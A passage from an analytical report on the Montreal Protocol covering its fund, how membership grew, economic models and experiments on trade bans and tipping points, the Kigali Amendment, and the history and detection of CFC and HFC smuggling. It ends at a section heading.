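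In November 2026 the parties agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027–29. The Ozone Secretariat reports that only $360 million of this is new money and the rest is left over from earlier budgets. The treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Several donors had disputed the panel's approach in July, when the United States and Australia argued that the previous budget had far exceeded what developing countries needed.

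### From 60 parties to 198

The OECD wrote in 1997 that very few developing countries apart from Mexico had joined before the London meeting. But more than twenty of the parties on UNEP's attendance list for the meeting were developing countries, including Brazil, Egypt, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand and Venezuela, which suggests that the OECD understated the early response. When these countries joined, the treaty offered them later deadlines and threatened non-parties with trade bans, but it had no fund. Those that joined after China proposed a fund in 1989 may have expected one. The most serious gap in 1990 was that the two largest developing countries, China and India, had not joined.

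Membership then grew quickly, reaching 163 by the autumn of 1997. The 24 states still outside had about 120 million people in total, out of more than five billion worldwide. None produced or consumed significant amounts of the chemicals, and most were either newly formed or at war.

The OECD judged that the Fund secured a critical mass of members by bringing in India and China, and that the trade bans then made it worthwhile for practically every other country to join. Economists have since modelled this kind of momentum as a tipping point. Brack (1996) also concludes that the trade provisions contributed significantly to attracting members. The OECD relied on Brack's book for part of its account, including the case of South Korea, so the two judgements are not independent.

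The OECD also conceded that nobody could separate the effect of the bans from that of the other incentives. Public concern about the ozone layer had risen sharply. Developing countries had their ten-year delay and could expect money and help with substitutes. The way the treaty counted consumption gave exporters a reason to press their customers to join. DuPont, the main American producer, had also announced in October 1986 that alternatives to the main CFCs could be on sale in volume within five years if the incentives were right. Even without a trade ban, a country that stayed with CFCs risked building its factories around a product that the leading companies were about to abandon.

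Nearly all of these considerations favoured joining for a small country that made no CFCs, so its accession is weak evidence that any one of them mattered. Countries that had reasons to stay out are more informative. If the OECD's account is right, South Korea is the only one of the three in this section that joined mainly because of trade.

The Protocol has 198 parties, including the European Union, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). By July 2026, 173 of them had ratified the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits HFCs. The ban on trading HFCs with non-parties does not begin until 2033, so these members accepted the limits more than six years before they could lose any trade by refusing. Some may have ratified in anticipation of the ban, but other motives, including access to the Fund, were evidently enough for many governments. Nineteen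 of the states that had not ratified were developing countries, and whether they do so as 2033 approaches will show whether the ban can influence them.

### Why few CFC plants moved

Article 4 is an obvious explanation for why the OECD found so few cases of CFC plants moving to non-parties. Parties banned imports of CFCs from non-parties and, from 1993, of refrigerators and spray cans that contained them, so a relocated plant could have sold only to the small and shrinking market outside the treaty.

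That market was small because so many states had joined, largely due to the Fund. By 1997, a company that wanted to move to a non-party could choose from 24 countries, mostly new or war-torn. The lack of relocation therefore cannot show how well the import ban would have worked if India and China had stayed outside, since a plant in either country could have supplied a large home market without exporting anything.

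Companies had little need to move outside the treaty countries, because the industry could still expand in the developing ones. OECD figures show that between 1986 and 1994 consumption of the main CFCs and halons nearly doubled in China, to 90,900 tonnes, and almost tripled in India, to 7,000 tonnes, while it fell by 88 per cent in the European Community. Much of the growth in China and India would have happened anyway as people bought refrigerators, and it is not evidence that European plants moved to Asia. But a count of plants in non-party countries leaves out the places where the industry was growing.

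Other rules discouraged parties from building new CFC plants. Developed countries could make extra CFCs, up to 15 per cent of their base-year output, to supply developing parties and reduce their need for factories of their own. The Fund would not pay to convert any project that began after December 1995, so no one could expect to build a CFC plant after that date and then collect money to close it. Indian producers told the Indian study's researchers that the extra output from developed countries was taking their customers and leaving their new plants underused.

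## When a trade ban makes joining worthwhile

According to the OECD, money brought India and China into the Montreal Protocol, and the trade bans then made joining worthwhile for almost everyone else. This explanation is right only if the bans put more pressure on outsiders as membership grew. Economists have modeled how that happens and when it fails, and have tested parts of the model in laboratory experiments with students and against the dates when governments ratified the treaty.

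### From free-riding to coordination

Economists call the ozone layer a public good because when one country protects it, every country benefits, including those that do nothing. Each government is therefore tempted to free-ride by leaving the cuts to others. Suppose that cutting CFCs costs a country 5 and brings a benefit of 2 to every country, including itself. Cutting then leaves a country 3 worse off than not cutting, whatever the others do. If eleven such countries all cut, each spends 5 and gains 22, which leaves it 17 better off than if none had cut. But any one of them would be better off by another 3 if it alone didn't cut. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty that only calls for cuts does not change it.

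Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, argued in *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* (1997) that a ban on trade with non-parties can make joining a treaty worthwhile. Each state that joins stops trading with those outside. An outsider loses little trade when there are few members, so it still gains by free-riding, but as membership grows it eventually loses more in trade than it saves by not cutting emissions. The number of members at which the balance shifts is the tipping point. Governments want to stay out below that number and join above it, so each government's choice depends on what it expects the others to do, which economists call a coordination game.

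Such a game can settle in two ways, with everyone inside the treaty or with no one. If everyone joins, the members never have to restrict trade. The threat of a ban is enough if governments believe it. They have some reason to doubt it, because a member that stops trading with outsiders loses customers and suppliers. The threat is more believable when production would otherwise move to outsiders, which is called leakage, because members then have their own reason to keep the outsiders' goods out.

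The other difficulty is getting started, since no government wants to join while membership is below the tipping point. A minimum participation clause can solve this, because a government then risks nothing by signing. If too few others follow, it has no obligations, and if enough do, it is better off inside. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, interpret the Montreal Protocol's entry rule this way. Their interpretation doesn't establish whether the rule's threshold of two-thirds of world consumption was close to the real tipping point.

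Barrett, Kaufman and Stiglitz (2024), in *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, give another example: MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships. Its members allow only ships that meet its technical standards into their ports. Tanker owners could ignore the standards while few ports applied them, but as more coastal states joined, substandard tankers had fewer places to unload. Tankers that meet the standards now carry more than 99 per cent of the oil shipped by sea.

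### The tipping point

Barrett and Dannenberg's model has a number of identical countries, each of which trades with all the others. Members of the treaty cut their emissions, trade freely with each other and put a tariff on goods from outsiders. A ban is in effect a tariff so high that nothing gets through. In the simpler version of the model, outsiders do not retaliate. The symbols are:

- N, the number of countries
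- k, the number of *other* countries that have joined, from the point of view of a country that is deciding
- α, what a country keeps by not cutting its emissions
- β, the benefit to each country when one country cuts
- a, a country's gain from trade with one partner if it taxes the partner's goods and the partner does not tax back
- b, its gain if neither side taxes the other
- d, its gain if only the partner imposes a tax

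Here a is larger than b, and b is larger than d. A country does slightly better by taxing a partner that doesn't respond, because the foreign seller absorbs part of the tax, and it does worse when it is the one paying. The two possible results for a country are:

if it joins: β(k + 1) + bk + a(N − k − 1)

if it stays out: α + βk + b(N − k − 1) + dk

A member enjoys its own cuts and those of the k others, trades freely with them and taxes the N − k − 1 countries outside. An outsider keeps α, enjoys the members' cuts for nothing and trades freely with the other outsiders, but pays tariffs to the k members. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the gain from joining:

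(b − d)k + (a − b)(N − 1 − k) − (α − β)

The term α − β is the net cost of cutting emissions. Each member would cost an outsider b − d in lost trade, and each outsider brings a member a − b in tariff gains. The tipping point is the value of k at which the gain from joining is exactly zero:

k = [(α − β) − (a − b)(N − 1)] / [(b − d) − (a − b)]

Suppose there are eleven countries and the earlier emissions figures apply, so α − β is 3. If a − b is 0.1 and b − d is 0.6, the top of the fraction is 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 2 and the bottom is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the tipping point is 4. A country that expects four others to join has nothing to gain or lose by joining, and one that expects five should join.

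Barrett and Dannenberg do not include payments to countries that join, but such payments are easy to add. If someone else pays each joining country 1, the net cost of cutting falls from 3 to 2 and the tipping point falls to 2.

| Other members | Gain from joining | Gain from joining with a payment of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 |

The payment matters most at the start, because once six others have joined, a country would gain by joining even without it. If all countries really were identical, donors could pay the first few to join and let the trade restrictions bring in the rest.

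Real countries differ in how much trade they would lose. Suppose that one of the eleven makes its own CFCs and would lose only 0.1 in trade for each member by staying out, instead of 0.6. Even if all ten others joined, joining would save it only 1 and cost it 3, so it would stay out unless somebody paid it more than 2. This was roughly the position of India and China. A country that imported all its CFCs might instead lose 1 for each member, and would want to join once three others had. Thailand was closer to this case.

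### When there is no tipping point

A tipping point exists only if the cost of joining is neither too low nor too high. In the example, a country that joined alone could gain at most 1 by taxing the ten others, and the last country outside would lose 6 by paying tariffs to all ten. The net cost of cutting emissions must therefore be between 1 and 6.

If the cost were 7, a country would stay out even after all ten others had joined. The prisoner's dilemma would remain, and threatening outsiders with trade restrictions would achieve nothing. If the cost were only 0.5, a country would join even if no one else did, so countries would not need to coordinate. Barrett and Dannenberg also describe a case where a country gains more by taxing a partner than it loses when a partner taxes it. The treaty may then settle with only some countries as members.

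Trade restrictions can bring every country into a treaty only if the last one outside would lose more in trade than it saves by ignoring the treaty's limits. The Montreal Protocol met this condition for most countries because substitutes for CFCs were on the way and the treaty gave poorer members time to adopt them. A treaty on AI chips would have to meet the same condition.

So far the outsiders have accepted the tariffs without responding. William Nordhaus made the same assumption in 2015, when he proposed a "climate club" whose members would tax imports from countries without a carbon price. Barrett and Dannenberg object that a promise not to retaliate is not credible, since an outsider does better by taxing a member that taxes it. They therefore add c, a country's gain from trade with a partner when both impose tariffs, which lies between b and d. The tipping point becomes:

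k = (N − 1)/2 + (α − β) / [2(b − c)]

If b − c is 0.5 in the example, the tipping point rises from 4 to 5 + 3 = 8. Retaliation makes joining less attractive because members now lose trade with every outsider, and outsiders recover part of what they lose from each member's ban. A country that joins alone ends up 8 worse off, compared with 2 before. The payment of 1 also has less effect, lowering the tipping point only to 7. If b − c were 0.3 or less, there would be no tipping point.

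With retaliation, the tipping point is always more than half of the other countries. A government that thinks each of the others is as likely to join as not will therefore consider it safer to stay out, even though every country would be better off if they all joined. Without retaliation, the tipping point can be below half, as in the example, and joining is then the safer choice.

The version with retaliation is probably the better guide to a trade ban, because a country that refuses to sell CFCs to an outsider loses the sale at once, even if the outsider does nothing in return. The members of the Montreal Protocol could bear this loss because the chemicals were a tiny part of their trade.

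### A laboratory test of linking trade to a public good

Even if a tipping point exists, countries may fail to reach it. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this on 600 undergraduates at two German universities, who played for money in groups of five. Each round, every student handed in either a red card, which contributed to the public good, or a black card, which did not. The instructions never mentioned trade or public goods.

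The groups could play two games. In the unlinked game, everyone received the full gains from trade whichever card they played, so black always gave a higher payoff. In the linked game, red players traded freely with each other, but trade broke down between red and black players. The formula with retaliation applies to the linked game, with α = 5, β = 2 and c = 0.

The researchers varied the value of trade. When it was high (b = 3), red paid better in the linked game once three of the other four players chose it. When it was low (b = 1), red paid better only if all four others chose it. With high-value trade, each player earned 22 tokens per round if everyone chose red and 17 if everyone chose black, but a player who chose red alone earned only 2. With low-value trade, the figures were 14, 9 and 2. Each token was worth four euro cents.

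The researchers also varied the rule for linking the two issues. Under the "unilateral" rule, the whole group had to play the linked game if even one player voted for it, but everyone could still choose either card. Under the "multilateral" rule, the group played the linked game only if enough players voted for it to reach the tipping point (three with high-value trade, four with low-value trade). Those who had voted for linking then had to play red, as in a treaty with a minimum participation clause. Twenty groups played under each combination of rule and trade value. Each group played five rounds of the unlinked game, then voted four times, playing five more rounds after each vote.

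| Rule and value of trade | Groups that ever linked (of 20) | Linked after first vote | Linked after last vote | Red cards in linked groups after last vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral, high | 19 | 16 | 16 | 94% |
| Multilateral, high | 19 | 10 | 19 | 99% |
| Unilateral, low | 20 | 20 | 15 | 72% |
| Multilateral, low | 15 | 8 | 15 | 100% |

In the opening rounds, without linking, players chose red 40 to 46 per cent of the time. Linking usually raised this share, but it was risky under the unilateral rule. With high-value trade, 15 of the 19 groups that linked coordinated very well and the other four failed. With low-value trade, all 20 groups linked at once, but fewer than half coordinated successfully. After the first vote, these 20 groups averaged 10.8 tokens per player per round, slightly less than the 11.3 they had averaged before linking.

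Under the unilateral rule, groups that failed to coordinate kept failing or gave up linking in 15 of 18 cases. Groups under the multilateral rule were slower to link, but nearly all that did succeeded, and those that hesitated could still try later. With low-value trade, groups under the multilateral rule earned more on average. With high-value trade, average earnings did not differ significantly between the rules, because groups under the unilateral rule linked earlier, which made up for their failures. The worst-performing quarter of groups did better under the multilateral rule at both trade values.

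Another forty groups needed the same majority to link, but their yes-voters did not have to play red. These groups did no better than those in which a single vote was enough. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude in the published version of the study, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (2022), that success required both a majority and a commitment by that majority. A declaration that many states support a trade ban would therefore be a poor substitute for a treaty that binds them once enough have ratified.

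Some players voted against linking under the multilateral rule, even though a yes vote could not leave a player worse off if everyone reasoned as the theory assumes. Questionnaire answers suggest a possible reason. Players who never played the linked game expected others to behave much the same in both games, while those who did play it expected a difference. Negotiators may face the same problem with governments that do not believe a trade ban will change what others do.

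The experiment used only values for which a tipping point exists, so it cannot show whether any real treaty has one. Its players were identical, while the Montreal Protocol had to attract both Thailand and China. It also assumed that players who did not link would keep trading freely.

### What the dates of ratification show

If membership of the Montreal Protocol had a tipping point, each ratification should have made the next more likely. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, looked for this effect in countries' ratification dates. He modeled joining as a game in which each government decides every period whether to ratify, and the benefits of membership grow over time. In this game, one country's ratification can hasten other ratifications by making joining more attractive, or delay them by making free-riding more attractive.

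*The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of research on why countries join environmental treaties, reports that Wagner found strong evidence of the first effect. Countries' influence on each other shortened the time to ratification by an average of 12 per cent, or 208 days. Wagner considered three reasons for this influence: dependence on trade, the risk to a country's reputation and its other dealings abroad, and a sense of fairness. Trade had the largest effect, reducing the time by 11 per cent.

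This supports the tipping model, but the effect is modest. If 208 days is 12 per cent of the total, the average country took between four and five years to ratify, and would have taken about seven months longer without the influence of others. Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, so a study of it has no permanent holdouts for comparison and can hardly find an effect larger than a delay. Measuring trade ties also does not isolate the effect of the bans, since a country that trades heavily with members may want to please them for other reasons.

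A comparison between treaties suggests that general goodwill between trading partners doesn't explain the link between trade and joining. Bellelli and colleagues describe a study by Eric Neumayer of six treaties and 175 countries. A country's imports and exports helped to explain whether it joined the three treaties that restrict trade: the Montreal Protocol, the Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals, and CITES, which protects endangered species. Trade made no significant difference for the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the Convention on Biological Diversity or its protocol on genetically modified organisms. If goodwill were the explanation, trade should have mattered for those treaties too.

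But countries influence each other even without a trade ban. In an earlier study of 258 environmental agreements, Bellelli and colleagues found that a country was up to 80 per cent more likely to ratify if all its neighbours had done so. This influence may explain some of the Montreal Protocol's ratifications. Their survey also cites studies in which treaties attracted more members if they had a participation threshold or offered financial help, and the Montreal Protocol had both.

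Countries can also put pressure on others through separate trade agreements. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman find that countries that liberalised trade through regional agreements ratified amendments to the Protocol faster, and faster still if the agreement itself committed them to take part in the Protocol. Refusing to ratify could then put much more trade at risk than trade in the chemicals alone.

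### Whether governments would have cut CFCs anyway

All of this assumes that the treaty required governments to do something they would otherwise have avoided, but it may not have. In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, Murdoch and Sandler (1997) concluded that cuts in CFC emissions during the late 1980s were consistent with each country acting alone in its own interest. Their earlier working paper, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, attributed most of the differences between countries to national income and two measures of how much each country valued the ozone layer. On this view, rich countries cut more because they wanted more protection and could afford it, and the first version of the treaty merely recorded what they would have done without it.

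The data behind this conclusion were poor. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, showed that many of the emission figures were estimates made to fill gaps, and that they overstated the cuts compared with what governments had reported to the United Nations. He argued that the method of filling the gaps had produced much of the neat relationship between income and cuts. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that these figures, from the World Resources Institute, were the information policymakers had at the time and so the right ones for studying their decisions. This is a fair defence of using the figures to study what governments believed, but a weaker one for using them to measure how much each government cut.

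In *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, Swanson and Mason (2002) compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and reached the opposite conclusion to Murdoch and Sandler. This comparison has a weakness too, because nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the treaty.

Even if Murdoch and Sandler were right, their finding would cover only the years before the trade bans began and before most countries had joined. A government that would have halved its CFCs on its own might not have given them up completely by 1996.

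Their view can also fit the tipping model. Suppose that five of the eleven countries in the earlier example would cut their emissions anyway. They lose little by joining, and since the tipping point is 4, the other six then want to join too. With retaliation, the tipping point is 8, so five willing countries would be too few. The trade bans may therefore have made no difference to the richest members but still influenced those that joined later.

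### The Kigali Amendment

In October 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties agreed to add HFCs to the Protocol. These coolants had replaced CFCs and do not harm the ozone layer, but they trap heat, in some cases thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Developed countries must cut their HFC consumption by 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries, including China and Brazil, have until 2045 to cut theirs by 80 per cent, and India and a group of mostly hot countries in the Middle East have until 2047.

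The amendment has a separate minimum participation clause for its trade ban. The amendment itself needed twenty ratifications to take effect, which it did in January 2019. The ban on trading HFCs with non-parties needed seventy and cannot begin before 1 January 2033. Governments reached seventy ratifications during 2019, so for most of the amendment's life every government has known that the ban is coming and when.

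More than a hundred parties have ratified since then, including Russia in 2020, China and India in 2021, and the United States and Brazil in 2022. The total reached 155 in October 2023 and 169 in November 2025, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/25* (2023) and *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025). Madagascar joined in August 2026 and Israel in October, bringing the total to 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties. The Secretariat had hoped for all 198 by the parties' 2026 meeting.

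The 23 that remained outside in October 2026 fall roughly into three groups:

- Afghanistan, Myanmar, South Sudan, Sudan, Ukraine and Yemen are at war or have been in recent years.
- Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Qatar are hot countries that export oil or gas. The amendment lets them ask for exemptions because of their heat, but this has not yet persuaded them to ratify.
- The rest are mostly small economies, such as Dominica, Monaco, Suriname and Timor-Leste, though they also include Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

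A government that disliked the limits and would join only to avoid the ban had reason to wait until 2032. But 175 parties joined earlier, which suggests that joining was only a small burden for them, partly because manufacturers around the world were already changing coolants. In the model, this means α − β was close to zero or negative for many of them.

The future ban may still have influenced some of them. A company that builds an air-conditioner factory in 2026 expects to use it well beyond 2033, so it will not want to depend on a coolant that members will by then be barred from selling it. A government that is sure to ratify eventually also has little reason to delay if it can receive money in the meantime. But it would be hard to tell these motives from the others using ratification dates alone. Pressure on the countries still outside should grow as 2033 approaches, because China, the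 United States, India, Japan and the European Union are all members and a non-party will then have few lawful sources of HFCs.

In the United States, the Senate approved the amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, five more than the two-thirds majority it needed. Barrett and colleagues present the vote as a success for the tipping model. They argue that the trade measure makes it in every country's interest to ratify once enough others have joined, and that this is why the amendment won support from both parties in a polarised country. Well over a hundred countries had ratified by the time of the vote, so an American company that made HFCs or equipment containing them did have reason to worry about being barred from trading with those countries when the ban took effect in 2033.

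However, they cite nothing from the Senate's debate to show that the ban won votes, and senators had simpler reasons to approve the amendment. Congress had already passed a law in December 2020 requiring the United States to cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036, the same cut the amendment requires. American companies would have to make the cuts whether or not the Senate approved the amendment, so ratifying it added almost nothing to their costs. When joining adds so little cost, even a weak trade threat is enough to make it worthwhile. The vote is therefore weak evidence on whether a ban could persuade a country to accept limits it did not already want.

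## Illegal trade in CFCs and HFCs

A government that joins the Montreal Protocol still has to make its own companies obey the limits. In the mid-1990s smugglers began moving CFCs into rich countries. After 2012 factories in China secretly made a CFC whose production was banned worldwide, and traders now evade the European Union's limits on HFCs. Most of these chemicals moved between parties with different deadlines or stayed inside the party that made them, so the cases do not show that Article 4 failed at its main task of blocking trade with non-parties.

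### CFC smuggling in the 1990s

When developed countries phased out CFCs at the end of 1995, many of their refrigerators and car air conditioners still ran on them and needed refilling. The alternatives cost more than CFCs, and much more than black-market CFCs.

The OECD put the illegal trade at 20,000 tonnes a year. *Unfinished Business* (Clark and Newman, 2001), a report for the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), equates this to more than 12 per cent of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals at the time. The EIA is a British-American campaign group that has investigated the trade since the mid-1990s. Down To Earth's *The main source of the illegal trade in ozone-gobbling chemicals* gives a figure of some 30,000 tonnes. None of these estimates can be precise, because illegal sales go unreported.

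Russia was the main source of illegal CFCs at first. It missed the deadline for ending production and, according to Down To Earth, was still running seven factories in 1996, with a combined quota of 52,700 tonnes, half of it for export. British industry sources told The Independent that Russia could make at least 100,000 tonnes a year, far more than it needed.

China and India, as Article 5 countries, could lawfully make CFCs until 2010. China's output reached 44,000 tonnes in 1996, and according to EIA the country replaced Russia as the main source of contraband. One European company, Taifun, imported 650 tonnes of CFCs and 365 tonnes of halons from China over three years. In 2001 its director received a suspended prison sentence and a fine of about €230,000, or less than €230 per tonne. EIA describes the case as the first of its kind to reach a court in the European Union.

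Smugglers could hide new CFCs among legal shipments by falsifying the papers on their contents or destination. This was possible because developed countries could still make CFCs for developing ones, goods could pass through a port on their way to another country, and recycled CFCs did not count towards the treaty's limits.

The treaty's drafters had not expected a black market, and Clark and Newman write that it surprised enforcement agencies, especially in Europe. EIA set up a dummy company to investigate, and within days the company received offers of large quantities of CFCs from Europe and the Far East, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Many Nations Circumventing Ban on CFCs, Environmental Group Says*. The group estimated that 6,000 to 10,000 tons a year were entering Europe. Because the United States taxed CFCs, American authorities could also prosecute smugglers for tax fraud. One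 such case in 1996 involved $22 million.

### Licences and the closure of Russia's factories

UNEP's *Annex IV* (1997) sets out two new articles that the parties agreed on in September 1997. Article 4B requires each party to license imports and exports of controlled substances, whether new, used, recycled or reclaimed. Parties had to start licensing by January 2000 or within three months of the article taking effect for them, whichever was later.

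Licences let governments compare records. If one country licenses the export of 50 tonnes to a neighbour that records only 20 tonnes arriving, officials know to look for the other 30. But the exporter did not have to notify the importing government or wait for its consent. The OECD also reports that the parties rejected a proposal to ban trade in the chemicals with any party that failed to set up a licensing system, although they banned such trade with non-parties.

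Under Article 4A, a party that is still making a chemical for ordinary domestic use after its deadline must ban exports of used, recycled and reclaimed supplies of it, except for destruction. The rule targeted countries such as Russia, where exporters could pass off new CFCs as recycled ones. It also kept recycled material in the country, where it could replace some new production. Russia had already agreed that from July 1996 it would export such chemicals only to developing parties and other former Soviet states.

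The new articles bound only the states that ratified them, and just 63 had done so by October 2001. By then donors had acted directly on supply by paying Russia to close its CFC factories. edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories* reports that Russia made about 9 per cent of the world's CFCs but had almost half the production capacity. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund that could help former communist countries outside the Multilateral Fund, offered $10 million towards the closures, and donors added more through the World Bank. The Facility had also approved $60 million to convert the Russian industries that used CFCs.

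Smuggling into the United States and the European Union seemed to be declining by 2001. Clark and Newman partly credit an American task force and a European ban on selling or using CFCs. The ban made the black market easier to spot, since sellers could no longer claim the goods were old or recycled.

But the trade was already moving to developing countries, which had to freeze their consumption from July 1999. Smugglers brought about 880 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals into India between early 1999 and March 2000, roughly 12 per cent of national consumption. Some of this came through Nepal, which introduced import licences in 2001 and set a ceiling of 26 tonnes for the year. Traders there still held bank letters of credit for 368 tonnes, fourteen times the ceiling.

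The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Illegal trade of ODS* estimates that 7,000 to 14,000 tonnes of CFCs were smuggled in 2005. This was less than in the 1990s, but legal trade had also shrunk, and the illegal trade was still equal to 10 to 20 per cent of it.

### How scientists detected new CFC-11

Developing countries had to end CFC production by 2010, apart from a few exempt uses. CFC-11 continued to leak from old insulating foam, but scientists expected the leaks to dwindle. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that CFC-11 emissions rose by about a quarter after 2012.

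They worked this out from the concentration of the gas in the atmosphere. CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime of about 57.5 years, which means that natural processes destroy about 1.7 per cent of it each year. With no emissions at all, the concentration would fall at that rate. Any slower fall means that new emissions are replacing part of the loss:

emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the amount in the atmosphere

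The treaty's scientific panel reports that the concentration of CFC-11 fell by 0.8 per cent a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 0.5 per cent a year from 2014 to 2018 (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021, *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*). Emissions were therefore replacing about 0.9 percentage points of the 1.7 per cent lost each year in the first period, and about 1.2 in the second. With a more detailed model, Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions rose from about 54,000 tonnes a year to 67,000, an increase of 13,000, give or take 5,000.

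A slower fall could also mean that the atmosphere was destroying less CFC-11. Montzka and colleagues tested this with simulations of the weather and found that changes in the stratosphere might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. Two other observations pointed to new emissions. The gap in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had widened by half, as it would if emissions in the north had risen. And at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with industrial pollutants in air arriving from eastern Asia.

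Old foam was an unlikely source of the CFC-11, because it would have had to leak about twice as fast as it had fifteen years earlier. The remaining explanation was unreported production.

Rigby, Park and colleagues narrowed down the location in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). They took measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where the wind brings pollution from the mainland, and used weather models to trace each plume to its source. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase coming mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces.

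This explains about 60 per cent of the global increase, but with a margin of 40 percentage points either way. Nobody has located the rest, because much of the world has no monitoring stations close enough to trace emissions. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), from the American agency that runs one of the two global monitoring networks, gives slightly revised figures and shows how emissions later fell:

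| CFC-11 emissions, thousand tonnes a year | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Peak years (from 2014 to 2017 or 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

### Why China's foam makers went back to CFC-11

More than 85 per cent of the Chinese makers of polyurethane foam or its ingredients that EIA surveyed confirmed that they used CFC-11, according to EIA's *Unexpected CFC-11 emissions*. EIA thought that regulation had made the chemical attractive again. Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, summarises its argument that China tightened fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012 and in 2013 began phasing out the HCFC that had replaced CFC-11 in foam. The HCFC became more expensive, so some foam makers secretly returned to CFC-11. If EIA is right, the HCFC phase-out under the Montreal Protocol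 helped to undermine the treaty's earlier ban on CFCs.

Chinese inspectors were unlikely to notice foam makers using CFC-11 illegally. They focused on about fifty licensed chemical producers, while the foam industry consisted of many small firms that bought their ingredients ready mixed. Inspectors would have had to test the mixtures for CFC-11, but they had no procedures or equipment for this because nobody expected the chemical to come back into use.

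At a treaty meeting in July 2018, China's delegation denounced EIA's report as "baseless accusations" but said the government was investigating. Between August and October, inspectors visited 1,172 companies. They found products containing CFC-11 at ten of them and identified two illegal production sites, with 29.9 tonnes between them. By November the delegation was calling China's monitoring system "extremely weak". China ran a second inspection campaign in 2019, offered rewards to informants and began monitoring carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. It raised the penalties in 2024.

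The 29.9 tonnes the inspectors found amounted to less than half a per cent of the extra CFC-11 emissions measured from eastern China in a single year. Either the inspectors missed most of the production or much of it had already stopped. Measurements of related chemicals suggest that production was falling during 2017 and 2018, so part of the decline may have come before the inspections. Global emissions then dropped sharply in 2019, after the publicity and the first inspection campaign, but the timing alone cannot show how much each contributed.

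Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that unreported production added 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes to CFC-11 emissions by 2019. They expect this to delay the recovery of the ozone layer by 0.4 to 1.3 years worldwide and by up to three years over the Antarctic. More CFC-11 probably remains in foam made with the unreported gas and will leak out over decades.

The parties never formally blamed or penalised China. But outsiders had discovered the breach before the treaty's own institutions did, which worried the parties, and in 2024 they approved $400,000 to assess sites for new monitoring stations. Measurements have since shown a similar discrepancy for HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that factories release as a by-product of making other chemicals. The *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025) finds that actual emissions in 2023 exceeded reported ones by 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes.

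### HFC smuggling

HFC smuggling first appeared in the European Union, which began to limit supplies while developing countries could still expand theirs. EIA (2025) calculates that a smuggler can make more than €20,000 in profit on each tonne sold in the EU. In 2022 the European industry estimated that illegal HFCs might account for as much as 30 per cent of the market and cost the industry up to €640 million a year in profits. Companies that want tougher enforcement have reason to choose a high figure, but the government of the German state of Hesse found a similar share when it surveyed car repair shops in 2019. It concluded that about a quarter of the HFC-134a used there was illegal. About 68 per cent of respondents did not know whether the gas they bought fell within the legal quota.

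The EU's HFC quotas apply to imports rather than sales, so illegal gas is hard to distinguish from legal gas once it is inside the EU. Germany changed its law in 2021 to make every seller document the origin of its HFCs. Online marketplaces have made enforcement harder by giving smugglers access to customers in many countries.

Prosecutors increasingly use tax and customs law, as American prosecutors did in the 1990s. In March 2025 Romania's anti-fraud authority pursued two companies over about €2 million in damages from sales on which they had not properly paid tax. American prosecutors have won their first conviction in a case with charges under the 2020 law that limits HFCs. The defendant smuggled HFCs across the border in vehicles and offered them for sale online. EIA reports that seizures of ozone-depleting chemicals and HFCs rose by 115 per cent between the ninth and tenth rounds of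 Operation Demeter, an international customs campaign, though the rise could reflect better policing as well as more smuggling.

The Kigali Amendment extended compulsory licensing to HFCs, but many countries' licensing systems are weak. The Ozone Secretariat reviewed 100 systems and found that only 70 explicitly made exporters get a licence, although Article 4B requires one. About a quarter covered goods in transit, and 25 were fully electronic and linked to customs clearance. A party has to report that it has set up a system, but nobody checks whether it works. Since 2019, between 79 and 87 parties a year have also failed to report where their imports came from, which makes it harder to compare buyers' and sellers' records.

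EIA believes that HFC smuggling could surpass the levels CFC smuggling reached. Developing countries consumed about 645,000 tonnes of HFCs in 2023, spread over 58 chemicals and mixtures, and most of these countries must cut their consumption by 10 per cent by 2029. European limits will be much tighter by then, so the price difference that rewards smugglers is likely to remain.

### Why Article 4 could not stop this trade

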